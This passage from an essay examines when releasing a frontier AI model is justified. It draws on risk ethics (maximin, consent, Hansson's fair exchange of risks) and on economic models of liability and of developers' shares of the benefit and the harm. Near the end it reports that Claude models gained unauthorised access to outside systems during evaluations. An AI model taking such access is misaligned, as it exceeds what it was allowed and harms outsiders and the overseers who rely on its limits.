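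Shrader-Frechette reserves maximin for society's decisions under uncertainty, when reliable probabilities are missing, and especially for possible catastrophes. Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, similarly suggests that the rational response depends partly on whether probabilities are available. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* explains another way to defend a focus on the worst case, which is to give bad outcomes extra attention even when their probabilities are known. Shrader-Frechette relies mostly on ignorance of the probabilities. Expert estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe run from zero to 99%, so frontier AI looks like the sort of case she had in mind.

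Even so, following maximin can mean giving up too much. John Rawls, the philosopher who did most to defend it, thought it was most convincing when three conditions all held: the probabilities are unknown, the cautious choice gives up little that anyone cares about, and the alternative could have an intolerable outcome. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein argues that eliminating the worst cases of AI would sacrifice extraordinary gains in health and safety as well as money. He would compare how bad the worst case is with how much is lost by avoiding it, which regulators can often do roughly without knowing any probabilities. He still thinks strong precautions are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability if waiting for more information would be imprudent.

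This seems a better rule for AI than maximin alone. Holding back one very capable model for six months gives up much less than banning the technology, and might avoid much of the same danger. Maximin also doesn't clearly favor either choice if holding back could also end in catastrophe, such as a pandemic that the model would have helped to stop. Shrader-Frechette's table doesn't cover this case, because in it nothing terrible can happen once the plants have closed.

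### Sunstein and other critics

Sunstein had criticised Shrader-Frechette's *Risk and Rationality* in his book *Risk and Reason* (2002), a defence of what he called a "cost-benefit state". He took her to be arguing that risk decisions should not rely on scientific fact and cost-benefit analysis, that ordinary people rather than experts should make them, and that risk is a question of value and not of fact. In a review also titled *Risk and Reason*, Shrader-Frechette (2003) replied that he had misread her on all three points. She wrote that five of her book's twelve chapters criticised the misuse of cost-benefit analysis and called for better science, and that two argued against people who think risk is purely subjective. She had also asked for both expert analysis and public deliberation.

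Shrader-Frechette is right about facts and cost-benefit analysis, which she has defended at length elsewhere. But Sunstein was closer to the truth about who should decide than she admits. In her last chapter, she has experts argue for rival positions but leaves the final decision to a democratic process "rather than to experts".

Sunstein and Shrader-Frechette also disagree about why the public fears some risks more than experts do. Sunstein blames ignorance of probabilities and alarming news coverage. He thinks it irrational to demand money for controlling industrial toxins, which by his figures kill 60,000 Americans a year, but not for programmes that encourage exercise and a better diet. Shrader-Frechette answers that people have a right to decide how much to exercise, while polluters have no right to impose their waste on others. She adds that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found experts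 just as prone to error as everyone else when they judged probabilities without data on how often something happens. That finding weakens the case for trusting experts' estimates about new AI systems, though it does not make the public's estimates any better.

Shrader-Frechette objected that American law makes people prove that a nuclear accident caused their illness, which some of the injured will be unable to do. *Nuclear Questions, Unclear Answers*, a hostile review in Reason of her work on nuclear power, replies that victims face this difficulty throughout the law, and that she never shows why her idea of equal protection is better than the one courts use. The reply shows that nuclear victims are not a special case, but a common rule can still leave injured people without compensation.

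Gibbons (1992), in *Book Review*, admires *Risk and Rationality* but suggests that changing that rule could make her other reforms less necessary. Victims would only have to show that a recognised risk had caused harm, and the company would pay in proportion to how much it had added to the risk. The coke ovens in the earlier example cause one of every 51 cancers among residents. Each patient could recover one fifty-first of their loss, and the steel mill would pay in full for the one extra cancer. It would have a reason to cut emissions even if no regulator required it. Gibbons doubts that Shrader-Frechette would be satisfied, because people would receive money for a harm they never agreed to and would have no part in the decision.

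### False alarms that cost lives

Shrader-Frechette writes that if decision-makers wrongly reject a safe technology, "the main losses for industry are economic". Companies' losses are mostly financial anyway, but her argument depends on the stronger claim that nobody else loses anything as serious.

Sunstein disputes that claim. He argues that regulation makes people poorer and poorer people die younger, so a strict rule can cause more deaths than it prevents. Shrader-Frechette objects that Sunstein has no controlled experiments or statistical analysis to show that regulation typically causes poverty.

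With AI, a critic can argue more directly. Suppose a safe model would have brought a cure six months sooner for a disease that kills 1,000 people a month. A false alarm that blocked the model would result in 6,000 deaths. A false alarm could also keep hospitals from using a model that finds security flaws, leaving them exposed to hackers. The patients in both cases are vulnerable in the way Shrader-Frechette describes. They know little about the model, and they would find it even harder than a cancer victim to prove in court that the decision to block it had harmed them.

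She could answer that releasing a dangerous model harms people, while holding back a safe one only fails to help them, and that harming is worse. This argument has some force when a company withholds its own product, but less when a government forbids the release, because stopping someone else's rescue is different from declining to attempt one. In either case, if the delay killed 6,000 people and the release would have killed 100, harming would have to be much worse than failing to help to justify the delay.

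Her burden of proof allows for such cases, because a developer could rebut the presumption with evidence that its model would save lives. But the developer of a general-purpose model could point to medical research while earning most of its money from something else, so a regulator should ask what a general release would add. If medical researchers could get most of the benefit through restricted access, the hope of a cure would be a poor reason to release the model to everyone.

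### When the public chooses more danger

The five reasons for protecting the public can conflict with the three for letting it decide. Shrader-Frechette says that laypeople typically want less public risk, and American opinion in 2026 mostly fits. But 37% of the people in the Politico poll would accept the risk from AI to stay ahead of other countries. If they became a majority, the public's right to decide would favour releasing an AI system even when its need for protection was a reason against doing so.

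Shrader-Frechette considers a similar case, in which people in Oregon vote for a copper smelter because they need the jobs, even though it threatens their health. She blames society for leaving them with that choice, but does not think this justifies taking away their vote. In her view, laypeople often have "the right to be wrong". But national safety standards would already be in place, and no community could agree to weaker ones.

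That works reasonably well for a smelter, because the nation can set the minimum and the town can decide the rest. A frontier AI model usually reaches the whole country at once, so the national standard largely settles whether it can be released. If the public sets that standard, a majority can accept the danger on everyone's behalf. If experts set it to protect the public from its own choice, they impose loss weights the public has rejected.

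Shrader-Frechette often writes as if "the public" and "potential victims" were the same people. They may be the same near a smelter, but in the vote that opened this discussion, the potential victims were the 400 people who lost. Giving the decision to those 400 alone would stop the majority from exposing them to the risk, but if all of them had to agree, one refusal could keep a useful system from everyone else.

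## Consent, compensation and Hansson's fair exchange of risks

A doctor who wants to try an experimental drug on a patient has to ask first, and the patient can refuse for any reason. Some people think AI developers should have to ask too. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should try to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström argues that the driver at least asked for permission, whereas Sam Altman, who was then about to release GPT-5, had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking.

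### A veto for everyone

If a release needed the agreement of everyone it exposed to risk, almost nothing would reach the market. If each person is 99.9% likely to agree, the chance that 1,000 people all agree is 37%, and the chance that 10,000 do is about one in 22,000. Even someone who isn't afraid of the system could refuse in order to get a large payment, because everyone else's benefit depends on their agreement.

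The same right would let people block much more than AI. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, points out that any resident of a town could forbid everyone else to drive there, and could stop a neighbour from heating a house with coal if they breathed the smoke. People would block one another, creating what he calls "a society of stalemates".

Consent could be required only for risks above some minimum probability, but the philosopher Robert Nozick saw a difficulty with this in 1974. Under a theory in which stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, no harm is too small to count, so it is hard to see how the theory could justify a minimum probability. Hansson agrees that any cut-off would have to come from outside the theory of rights. A rule that AI developers need no consent for risks below one in a million may be sensible, but whoever set that threshold would need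 to weigh false alarms against missed dangers.

### Tacit, hypothetical and representative consent

Since nobody can get explicit consent from eight billion people, defenders of consent have looked for weaker forms of it, such as tacit consent, which people show by their conduct. Someone who buys a cheap house beside an airport has arguably accepted the noise. But *Imposed Risk Controversies*, an article published by the Cato Institute, notes that new technologies usually arrive where people already live. Those people never chose to take on the danger, so staying where they are does not show that they agreed to it.

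People exposed to AI risks they did not choose also have no practical way to avoid them. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that someone carried aboard a ship asleep does not consent to the captain's rule by staying, because the only alternative is to jump into the sea. A user who gives an AI agent access to their email makes a real choice about their own messages, but the people who wrote to that user made no such choice and could avoid the risk only by giving up email.

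Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under fair conditions. Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society without knowing their place in it, and thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, a rule known as maximin. Harsanyi assumed they had an equal chance of being in any position and concluded that they would choose the highest average utility. In the vote among 1,000 people, someone following Harsanyi would allow the release if the probability of danger was below about 1.5%, while someone applying maximin would refuse at any probability above zero.

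Hansson concludes that people in such a situation would not all adopt the same rule for handling risk. If a philosopher assumes that they would, the rule settles the matter and their agreement adds nothing. The answer also depends heavily on who imagines the situation. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the dominant approach to studying existential risk rests on utilitarian, transhumanist and longtermist assumptions that do not represent most people's values. A developer whose staff held those views could sincerely report that everyone would accept a gamble that most people would turn down.

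That leaves representative consent, in which an elected body agrees on everyone's behalf. Virologists face a similar problem with gain-of-function research, in which they may make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. *Gain-of-Function Research* (Selgelid, 2016) observes that they could not ask everyone whom an escaped virus might infect, and suggests that community consent or a democratic process might replace individual consent. Häggström wants the same for AI, but AI risk would have to be at the centre of election campaigns and voters would have to be well informed about it. In August 2025 he thought neither condition was met.

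Representative consent is the only one of the four that people could actually give to a frontier AI release, but it is not consent in the medical sense. Häggström reports that Hansson thinks it inappropriate to call a procedure "informed consent" if individuals have no right to opt out. The 400 people who lost the vote would have representatives, but those representatives would lose too. This version of the consent account is therefore the democratic account, with the same trouble protecting minorities.

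A legislature would also need to know how many releases it was agreeing to. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of AI development ending in human extinction. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% chance of extinction, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be slightly less than half.

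### Consent from people with few alternatives

Even where individuals can consent, their consent may not be worth much. In chapter 5 of *Risk and Rationality*, Shrader-Frechette describes a "consent dilemma". The people best able to consent to a dangerous job are those who understand its long-term risks and can afford to turn it down, and they usually do. Those who accept tend to be less educated or short of money, which casts doubt on whether they accepted freely.

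Her main example is coal mining in Appalachia, a poor region of the eastern United States. By her account, companies based elsewhere controlled 80% of the land and mineral rights there, as well as the only jobs. A miner could understand every danger and be paid well, but still have to take the job, go without work or leave home. She compares the miners to prisoners who volunteer for risky medical experiments in return for early release. Medical ethicists came to reject that kind of consent because the setting was too coercive.

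Many economists take a more favourable view of such bargains. *Environmental Risk Management through Insurance*, a 1987 article, argues that workers and employers can agree on a package of higher wages and accident compensation that suits both sides, leaving the worker with some of the risk. This is plausible for a worker with several offers, but much less so in a region with only one employer, which has little reason to pay extra for dangerous work.

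Shrader-Frechette concludes that risk evaluators must either give up the traditional doctrine of free, informed consent or provide extra compensation to people who would otherwise be unlikely to agree. Extra pay improves the bargain but hardly makes the choice freer, because a desperate person finds a large offer even harder to refuse. Having more employers to choose from would do more for the miners' freedom than extra pay, while banning the jobs would do less because it would take away one of their few options.

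AI products can put people in the same position. A freelance translator whose clients expect work at the speed of an AI agent may have to give the agent access to confidential files or lose the clients. The translator's click on "I agree" is some evidence of consent, but weaker than a click from a hobbyist who could close the program. A developer that counted both clicks equally would overestimate how willingly its users accepted the risk.

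### From a veto to a fair exchange

Hansson keeps the idea that people have a prima facie right not to have others expose them to risks to their health or property, but he does not give each person a veto. He calls the question of when other considerations override this right the exemption problem, and he works towards an answer by revising one rule after another.

| When may someone expose a person to a risk? | Why Hansson moves on |
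|---|---|
| 1. When a greater benefit to anyone outweighs it | It lets some people endanger others for their own gain |
| 2. When a greater benefit to that same person outweighs it | It would stop all car traffic, since strangers' driving does the person no good |
| 3. Also when several people face the same risk and the arrangement benefits the person | It allows people to exchange only identical risks |
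| 4. When the exposure belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the person's advantage | It would allow a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and barely gains |
| 5. When that system is also equitable | This is his proposal |

The third rule permits driving, because each driver endangers the others and may drive in return. The fourth also covers people who live near different factories. One person breathes the fumes from a factory whose product they never use, while someone far away breathes the fumes from a factory whose product the first person does use. The fifth gives everyone a claim to a fair share of the advantages. In Hansson's words, the exposure must be "part of an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

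Conventional risk analysis follows the first rule, and so does Altman when he justifies some bad things happening by the much greater good he expects from AI. Under the fifth rule, a developer has to justify the risk to each person who bears it. The 400 non-users in the vote get nothing from the system, so the gains of the other 600 cannot justify exposing the non-users to risk unless they receive something in exchange.

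Selgelid finds Hansson's condition too strict. Science and technology benefit some people much more than others, so if the condition is absolute, even a small unfairness would rule out research that greatly benefited nearly everyone. He suggests that overriding the right not to be exposed to risk is acceptable to the degree that the system is equitable and works to people's advantage. This version is more workable, but a regulator approving or blocking a model would have to decide how equitable and how advantageous the system must be.

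Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, starts from two conflicting rights. People have a right not to face relevant risks without sufficient reason, and a limited right to do things that put others at some risk. A general ban on risks like those of ordinary driving would restrict freedom too much, while a general permission for graver risks would protect people too little. Releasing a frontier model seems to belong with the graver risks. Forbidding a handful of companies to release one model restricts few people's freedom, so the companies should have to give sufficient reasons for releasing it.

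A harder problem for Hansson is what counts as the system. Someone who has never used AI has still gained enormously from vaccines, electricity and clean water. If the system is modern technology as a whole, almost any new risk could be acceptable, because the old benefits are so large. If it is frontier AI alone, the same person may be bearing a risk without benefiting. The narrower reading seems better here, because vaccines would still exist if a company held back its next model, so people do not receive them in exchange for the risk from that model.

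### Seven questions about a release

Hansson and the philosopher Hélène Hermansson turned these ideas into seven questions about the people exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who make decisions about it. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026) applied the questions to a new type of small nuclear reactor in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*. The same questions can be asked about a frontier AI release.

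1. *To what extent do the risk-exposed benefit?* Users benefit directly. Others may gain later from research or cheaper services, or may gain nothing.

2. *Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair?* The answer depends on a theory of fairness, which the model does not supply. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand also use this question to check whether people who already face risks would face additional ones. A hospital with old software might be in that position if a model were good at finding security flaws.

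3. *Can redistribution or compensation make it less unfair?* Money can look like a bribe, so they mention compensation in kind. Anthropic's decision to give Claude Mythos Preview to partners for defensive work did something similar, because it let some of the organisations that hackers might attack protect themselves first.

4. *To what extent do those who run the risk decide on it?* Users can choose which files to share with an agent. Outsiders have almost no say unless their government intervenes.

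5. *Do they have all the relevant information?* Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand count information as relevant if it would affect what a person does. People outside OpenAI had too little to judge how likely GPT-6.1 Astra was to cause harm.

6. *Are there risk-exposed people whom nobody can inform or include?* There are, including small children and people not yet born.

7. *Does the decision-maker benefit from other people's exposure?* A developer that sells access to the model does. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand treat this as a question about trust, because people may stop cooperating with a decision-maker who profits from endangering them.

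The questions are most useful for locating a problem. If only the fifth answer is bad, the developer can publish more, but that will not help much if the fourth is bad. The questions do not produce a score, and two people could give the same answers and still disagree about whether to release the model, since one may think a large benefit makes up for having no say.

Hansson later built a three-step method around the same roles in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018). Analysts first identify who holds each role, then look for troubling combinations, and then examine fairness, rights and power in more detail. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (2025), which applies the method to a blockchain technology, singles out people who decide and benefit without a matching share of the exposure, and people who are exposed but have neither benefit nor influence. Hansson intends the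 method to supplement an ordinary risk analysis, so the analyst would still need the probability of danger.

### What a developer would have to show

Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand apply Hansson's condition to a principle of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which says that nuclear facilities "must yield an overall benefit". They rewrite the principle to require a benefit, in money or in kind, for the people near the plant who bear the risk. Under the same condition, a developer that now justifies a release by arguing that the model will do more good than harm would have to say how each group exposed to the risk would benefit.

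Engineers write structured arguments, called assurance cases, to show that a system is safe enough. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) extends these to ethics. The developer identifies every group that bears a risk, works out the hazards for each, and records the risks that remain after safeguards. The argument that the system is just has to take those remaining risks into account. The developer also has to show that the benefits are real or foreseeable, and the paper supports this requirement with Hansson's remark that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits".

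The best evidence for developers would be benefits to people who never use their products. If Amodei is right that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, nearly everyone could gain, and frontier AI might easily meet the condition. But these cures are still only a forecast, and people who could not afford them would receive a small share of the advantages. The experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rated AI users and other affected members of the public as the most vulnerable to AI risks, and the companies that supply computing power and data as the least vulnerable.

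Under the usual if-then rules in companies' safety frameworks, staff check how dangerous a model is and how strong its safeguards are, but they could complete every step without asking who bears the remaining danger. On present evidence, developers have not shown that they meet Hansson's condition, though some may be able to. His rule puts the burden of proof on whoever imposes the risk, so this lack of proof would count against a release that seriously endangers outsiders.

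### Paying people for the risk

Compensation is one way to turn a one-sided risk into an exchange. Nozick considered three ways to treat an action that might violate someone's rights. Society could forbid it, allow it if the agent compensates those harmed, or allow it if the agent compensates everyone who faced the risk.

The choice between the last two depends partly on whether a risk is itself a harm. Steigleder discusses the legal philosopher Stephen Perry's argument that it is not. Suppose a quarter of the workers exposed to a toxin will fall ill. That figure describes the group, but each worker either has the characteristics that make the toxin dangerous or lacks them, and those who lack them have lost nothing. Claire Finkelstein, another legal philosopher, holds that being put at risk is itself a harm. On Perry's view, only the workers who fall ill have suffered a harm that calls for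 compensation, while on Finkelstein's view all the exposed workers have.

Whichever of them is right, paying everyone in advance can give both users and non-users a reason to agree. In the example of 600 users and 400 non-users, if the system has a 1% chance of being dangerous, each non-user loses 1 unit on average and each user gains 0.99. If each user pays 0.8 units into a fund for non-users, each non-user receives 1.2 units. Non-users are then 0.2 units better off on average, and users are 0.19 better off.

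At a 2% chance of danger, the non-users would need at least 800 units in total, but the users expect to gain only 588, so no payment can satisfy both groups. No bargain is possible above about 1.5%, which is also the release threshold for the 1,000 people as a whole. A duty to pay in advance would therefore make the users take the non-users' losses as seriously as their own gains.

This works only if the losses have a price. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson stressed that no payment can make up for some harms, such as death. A small risk of death can still have a price, and economists use such prices to calculate the value of a statistical life. But half the respondents in the Australian survey refused a 1% catastrophic risk even in exchange for enormous benefits. They might also refuse money, and then nobody could claim that compensation had secured their consent.

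Nozick also thought that people sometimes owe compensation for forbidding a risk. If the public bans someone with epilepsy from driving, it should make up for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis, because driving is an ordinary activity that almost everyone else may pursue. A company forbidden to release a frontier model has a much weaker claim to compensation, since releasing one is unusual and could endanger a great many people.

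### When the loss is larger than the company

To be compensated after the event, victims must be able to prove their claims. Hansson imagines three chemicals, each of which gives cancer to five of the 1,000 people exposed to it. The first causes a cancer that hardly anyone else gets, so all five victims can be identified. The second raises the number of leukaemia cases from 10 to 15, and nobody can tell which five it caused. The third raises the number of lung cancer cases from 100 to 105, which looks like chance variation. Paying every patient in proportion to the added risk, as Gibbons suggested, would help the second chemical's victims but not the third's.

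AI could cause harm of all three kinds. A company that finds an AI agent in its servers may be able to trace it to a developer. A slight rise in successful fraud after a model's release could cost people as much in total as that intrusion, but leave none of them with a legal case.

Under strict liability, victims would at least not have to prove carelessness, because the developer would have to pay for harm even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. That fits Hansson's idea of an exchange better than the liability for carelessness that Amodei favours, under which victims of a careful company bear their own losses. But a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose the developer in the earlier example is strictly liable and worth 90 units. It still loses 2 units from a false alarm, and society still loses 10.

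| Society's loss from a missed danger | Most the developer can lose | Society's release threshold | Developer's release threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 10% | 2.2% |
| 990 | 90 | 1% | 2.2% |
| 9,990 | 90 | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| 99,990 | 90 | 0.01% | 2.2% |

Although the developer is too cautious about the smallest loss, it is not nearly cautious enough about the largest, because once a disaster would bankrupt it, making the disaster a hundred times worse does not change its threshold. Liability is therefore least effective against the dangers people most want to prevent.

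A government may limit companies' liability for such losses. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear reactor operators to insure themselves and to contribute to a common pool after a serious accident, and in return limits what they have to pay. In 1991 Shrader-Frechette put the limit at about 1% of the possible losses from a catastrophe. She imagines someone who campaigns against nuclear power partly for fear of going uncompensated. Officials might call this fear a misperception, but she argues that they could remove it only by repealing the limit and guaranteeing full compensation.

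Defenders of the limit have argued that private companies would not have built reactors without it. If so, people near the plants were carrying risks that neither operators nor insurers would cover in full. An AI law with a similar limit could ensure that victims of moderate accidents received some compensation quickly, but in a catastrophe most of the loss would still fall on the victims or on taxpayers.

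In 2024 the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a stronger scheme for AI. Developers would be strictly liable, would have to carry insurance, and would pay punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. Suppose there are 99 such near misses for every catastrophe costing 9,900 units. Adding 100 units of punitive damages for each near miss would charge developers for the catastrophe without anyone having to collect the money after it happened. A developer worth 90 units could not pay the damages for even one near miss, which is one reason to combine them with compulsory insurance.

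This is probably the best design for losses in the middle of the table. It depends on near misses happening first and on courts recognising them. If the first serious accident is the catastrophe, the damages come too late. Insurers would have to estimate probabilities that experts dispute, and they too have limited assets. They also rely on most of their customers not having accidents in the same year, but one widely used model could injure thousands of policyholders at once.

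An insurer that refused to cover a model would give the public useful information, but a legislature would have to decide whether the refusal should block the model's release. If the legislature let the company release the model uninsured, it would be accepting the risk on everyone's behalf. Only prevention would help against extinction. According to a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), markets and governments are both likely to underinvest in prevention because much of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations.

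### Small chances of grave harm

Even if payment cannot make up for death, a developer might still justify imposing a tiny risk of it. Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that a principle is acceptable only if nobody could reasonably reject it. Each person objects on their own behalf, and a thousand small objections do not add up to one large one. Contractualists disagree about whether to judge a person's objection to a risk by the chance of harm beforehand or by what eventually happens to that person.

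On the "ex post" view, the person who dies can object to the full loss of their life, however improbable it was. This takes victims seriously, but it could bring back the veto. An aircraft will eventually fall on someone who never flies, and that person's loss is far greater than any passenger's inconvenience in having to take a train. The "ex ante" view, which the philosopher Johann Frick has defended, discounts each objection by the probability of the harm. Air travel is then easy to justify, provided that people on the ground also gain something from living in a society with aircraft.

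Suppose that an AI release gives each of the world's eight billion people a separate one-in-a-million chance of death. About 8,000 people will die. Suppose instead that the release carries a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone together. Häggström calculates the same expected toll of 8,000 and gives it serious weight, though he will not condemn the release on that figure alone. Each person faces the same risk in both cases, so the two are equivalent on the ex ante view. On the ex post view, the first case is harder to defend because it is almost certain to produce victims. Neither view explains why many people might find the second case worse, as Linnerooth-Buyer's smaller example suggested.

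Judging risks in advance, as the ex ante view does, has another awkward result. Hansson describes a gas leak at a chemical factory. Sending in the only qualified repairman would give him a 90% chance of dying. Releasing the gas would give each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-1,000 chance of dying, so about ten of them would probably die. Hansson thinks a rational person may refuse to send the repairman. The ex ante view goes further and favours releasing the gas, because no neighbour's objection is nearly as strong as the repairman's.

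A developer could exploit this reasoning by exposing the public to a small risk instead of exposing a few testers to a large one, even if more people died as a result. The repairman's objection would be much weaker if he had volunteered, and so would the testers'. Early trials with partners who know the risks and can refuse without hardship are therefore much easier to justify than a general release, as long as the trials endanger only the people who agreed to take part.

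## Whether developers take the gains while others bear the missed dangers

A developer that skips trials with willing testers and goes straight to a general release moves the danger onto people who never agreed to it. Critics such as Gary Marcus make a similar charge against the whole industry, that AI companies take the gains while everyone else bears the missed dangers. If they are right, developers would set the wrong threshold even with perfect estimates of every danger. But the charge is usually too vague to check, and a company could take a large share of the gains and still be too cautious.

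### The ratio of two shares

When a developer holds back a safe system, society loses the benefit of releasing it. Let b be the developer's share of that benefit and d its share of the harm from a dangerous release. The developer then loses bF from a false alarm and dM from a missed danger, so it is better off holding the system back when

p × dM > (1 − p) × bF, which is the same as p/(1 − p) > (b/d) × (F/M).

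The left-hand side is the odds of danger, meaning the probability that the system is dangerous divided by the probability that it is safe. Society's threshold for these odds is F/M, and the developer's is b/d times that.

In the opening example, b is 20% (2 of 10 units) and d is about 1.8% (18 of 990), so b/d is 11. Society's threshold of 1% equals odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying those odds by 11 gives 1 to 9, which is the developer's threshold of 10%.

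The critics are therefore right whenever b is larger than d. This holds even if b is small because, as defenders of the companies point out, users get most of the benefit from AI. The table shows the developer's threshold for several values of b and d when society's threshold is 1%.

| Developer's share of the benefit (b) | Developer's share of the harm (d) | b/d | Developer's release threshold |
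|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8% | 11 | 10% |
| 7.6% | 1.8% | 4.2 | 4.1% |
| 2.2% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 1.2% |
| 2.2% | 0.2% | 11 | 10% |
| 2.2% | 20% | 0.11 | 0.1% |

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, derive the same rule for a company with no competitors. The company's incentives match society's only if the share of the harm it pays for equals the share of the benefit it keeps.

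### How much of the benefit developers keep

Innovators usually keep very little of the value they create, because other firms copy them and prices fall. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators in the United States kept about 2.2% of it between 1948 and 2001 (range 1.3% to 3.3%). He inferred this from how much profit margins rose when productivity grew faster. In his central estimate, innovators capture about 7% of the gains from an innovation at first, and that share shrinks by about a fifth each year.

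Nordhaus counted only profits above a normal return on investment, which makes his figure too low for a release decision. A developer has already paid for the training by the time it has a finished model to test. If it cancels the release, it also loses the sales that would have recovered that money.

Economists at Stanford and elsewhere have measured what users gain from AI. In March 2026 Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month for a payment. Each person saw one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random. The answers implied that the average user would want $124.50 for the month. With 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the figure for July 2026 at $183 billion.

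Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate that developers earned $14.2 billion from consumers in 2025. If all of that counted as gain, developers would get 7.6% of the combined gains to developers and users. Collis found almost the same split for 2024, with about 93% going to users. The developers' true share of the consumer market is probably lower, because the $14.2 billion is worldwide revenue while the estimate of users' gains covers only Americans, and because running the models costs money. But survey answers about hypothetical payments are not very reliable, and people might have accepted less if the offer had been real.

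The survey also leaves out business customers, who now bring in much of the money. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same period of 2025. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) attributes the growth to demand from businesses. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI was earning at a rate of $50 billion a year at the end of November. Calculating b from these figures would also require an estimate of how much the businesses gain.

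Share prices are even harder to interpret. OpenAI lost $13.5 billion on operations in its latest quarter, yet investors reportedly valued it at $1.25 trillion in November (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Anthropic sold shares to the public that month at a $1.5 trillion valuation. If profits worth $1.5 trillion were 2.2% of the value Anthropic created, that value would total about $68 trillion. Investors may expect that much, or they may expect Anthropic to keep a far larger share than innovators usually do.

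Investors may also be wrong about how much developers will gain. Technology shares rose by nearly $6 trillion in the late 1990s. Nordhaus calculated that if the new companies kept 7% of the value they created, faster innovation would have justified a rise of only $410 billion. But a developer acts on the gain it expects, whether or not it arrives. A company whose shareholders have paid for enormous future profits will find a cancelled release more costly than one whose shareholders expect it to keep 2% of the value it creates.

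### Who bears a false alarm

The survey figures describe what users would lose if every AI tool disappeared, and they would lose much less if only one model were cancelled. Users in the survey had an average of 2.6 AI products, and those with several did not value access significantly more than the rest, which suggests that one tool can usually replace another. If a developer cancels a model, most of its customers can keep the old version or switch to a competitor.

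The developer's loss may then be larger than society's, because a rival gains the money the developer loses. Suppose that in the opening example a rival already sells a safe model that is nearly as good. Users now lose only 1 unit from a false alarm. The developer loses 6, as in the earlier example with a competitor, so its threshold is again 25%. But the rival gains those 6 units, so society loses only 1 and its threshold falls to 0.1%. The developer's share of the benefit, b, is 600%. So b can be far above the 2% or 8% that the averages suggest, especially for a model that is only slightly better than what people already have.

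The loss to users is also very uneven. Half of users would have given up every chatbot for a month for about $11, but 12% refused even $500. The amount people wanted depended most on how often they used the tools, and little on their income. A false alarm about a model with no good substitute would therefore mainly hurt a minority who rely heavily on AI, many of them for work.

Patients could lose more than any user, but the survey does not count them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their estimate leaves out any change in the pace of scientific discovery. Someone waiting for a medicine that a model would have helped to find may never have used a chatbot. If such losses raised society's cost of a false alarm in the opening example from 10 units to 50, society's threshold would rise from 1% to 4.8%. The developer's would stay at 10%, because it earns nothing from these patients. The two thresholds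 would be equal at a cost of 110 units, and above that the developer would be more cautious than society would want.

People in poorer countries may be in a similar position. A clinic with one doctor for thousands of patients could gain more from a good medical model than a city hospital, but it can pay far less, so a developer that looks only at revenue will give little weight to that larger benefit. Such a developer could easily be too reluctant to release a model used mainly to treat diseases of the poor, which is the opposite of the usual charge against developers. Most frontier models, however, are general products sold to businesses and subscribers, so developers have plenty of reason to release them anyway.

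### How much of the harm developers bear

Far less is known about d, which depends heavily on who is harmed. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a single developer that sells an AI product to households. Buyers who expect the product to harm them pay less for it, so the developer bears that expected harm. Harm to people who have not bought the product does not change its price, so the developer bears it only as a member of the public.

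In this model the developer also charges buyers the full value of the product, so b is 100%. In a country of a million households, d for harm to outsiders is one in a million, and the developer's threshold odds are a million times society's. Real companies keep much less of the benefit, but the contrast between customers and outsiders still holds as long as customers know about the danger. A user who doesn't know that an agent might delete their files will pay full price for the agent.

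A developer can also lose customers and investors after an accident, and these losses may be larger than the harm. When Anthropic's shares were offered at $83, each dollar of the share price represented about $18 billion of the company's value. If an accident did $100 million of damage and lowered the share price by one dollar, shareholders would lose about 180 times as much as the victims. For such accidents, the company would have a reason to be more careful than society needs it to be.

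It is unclear whether accidents move share prices like this. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and had fallen to around $95 by mid-afternoon. That fall erased about $300 billion in market value without any accident. A one-dollar effect would be very hard to detect among movements of that size.

Outsiders other than Hugging Face have suffered this kind of harm. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Anthropic has said its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during evaluations. Outsiders are even worse off when nobody can trace the harm to a developer, as with much fraud. If a developer kept 2.2% of the benefit of a release and bore only 0.02% of this sort of harm, it would gain from releasing a system until the chance of danger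 reached 53%, even if society's threshold was 1%.

### What Anthropic told its investors

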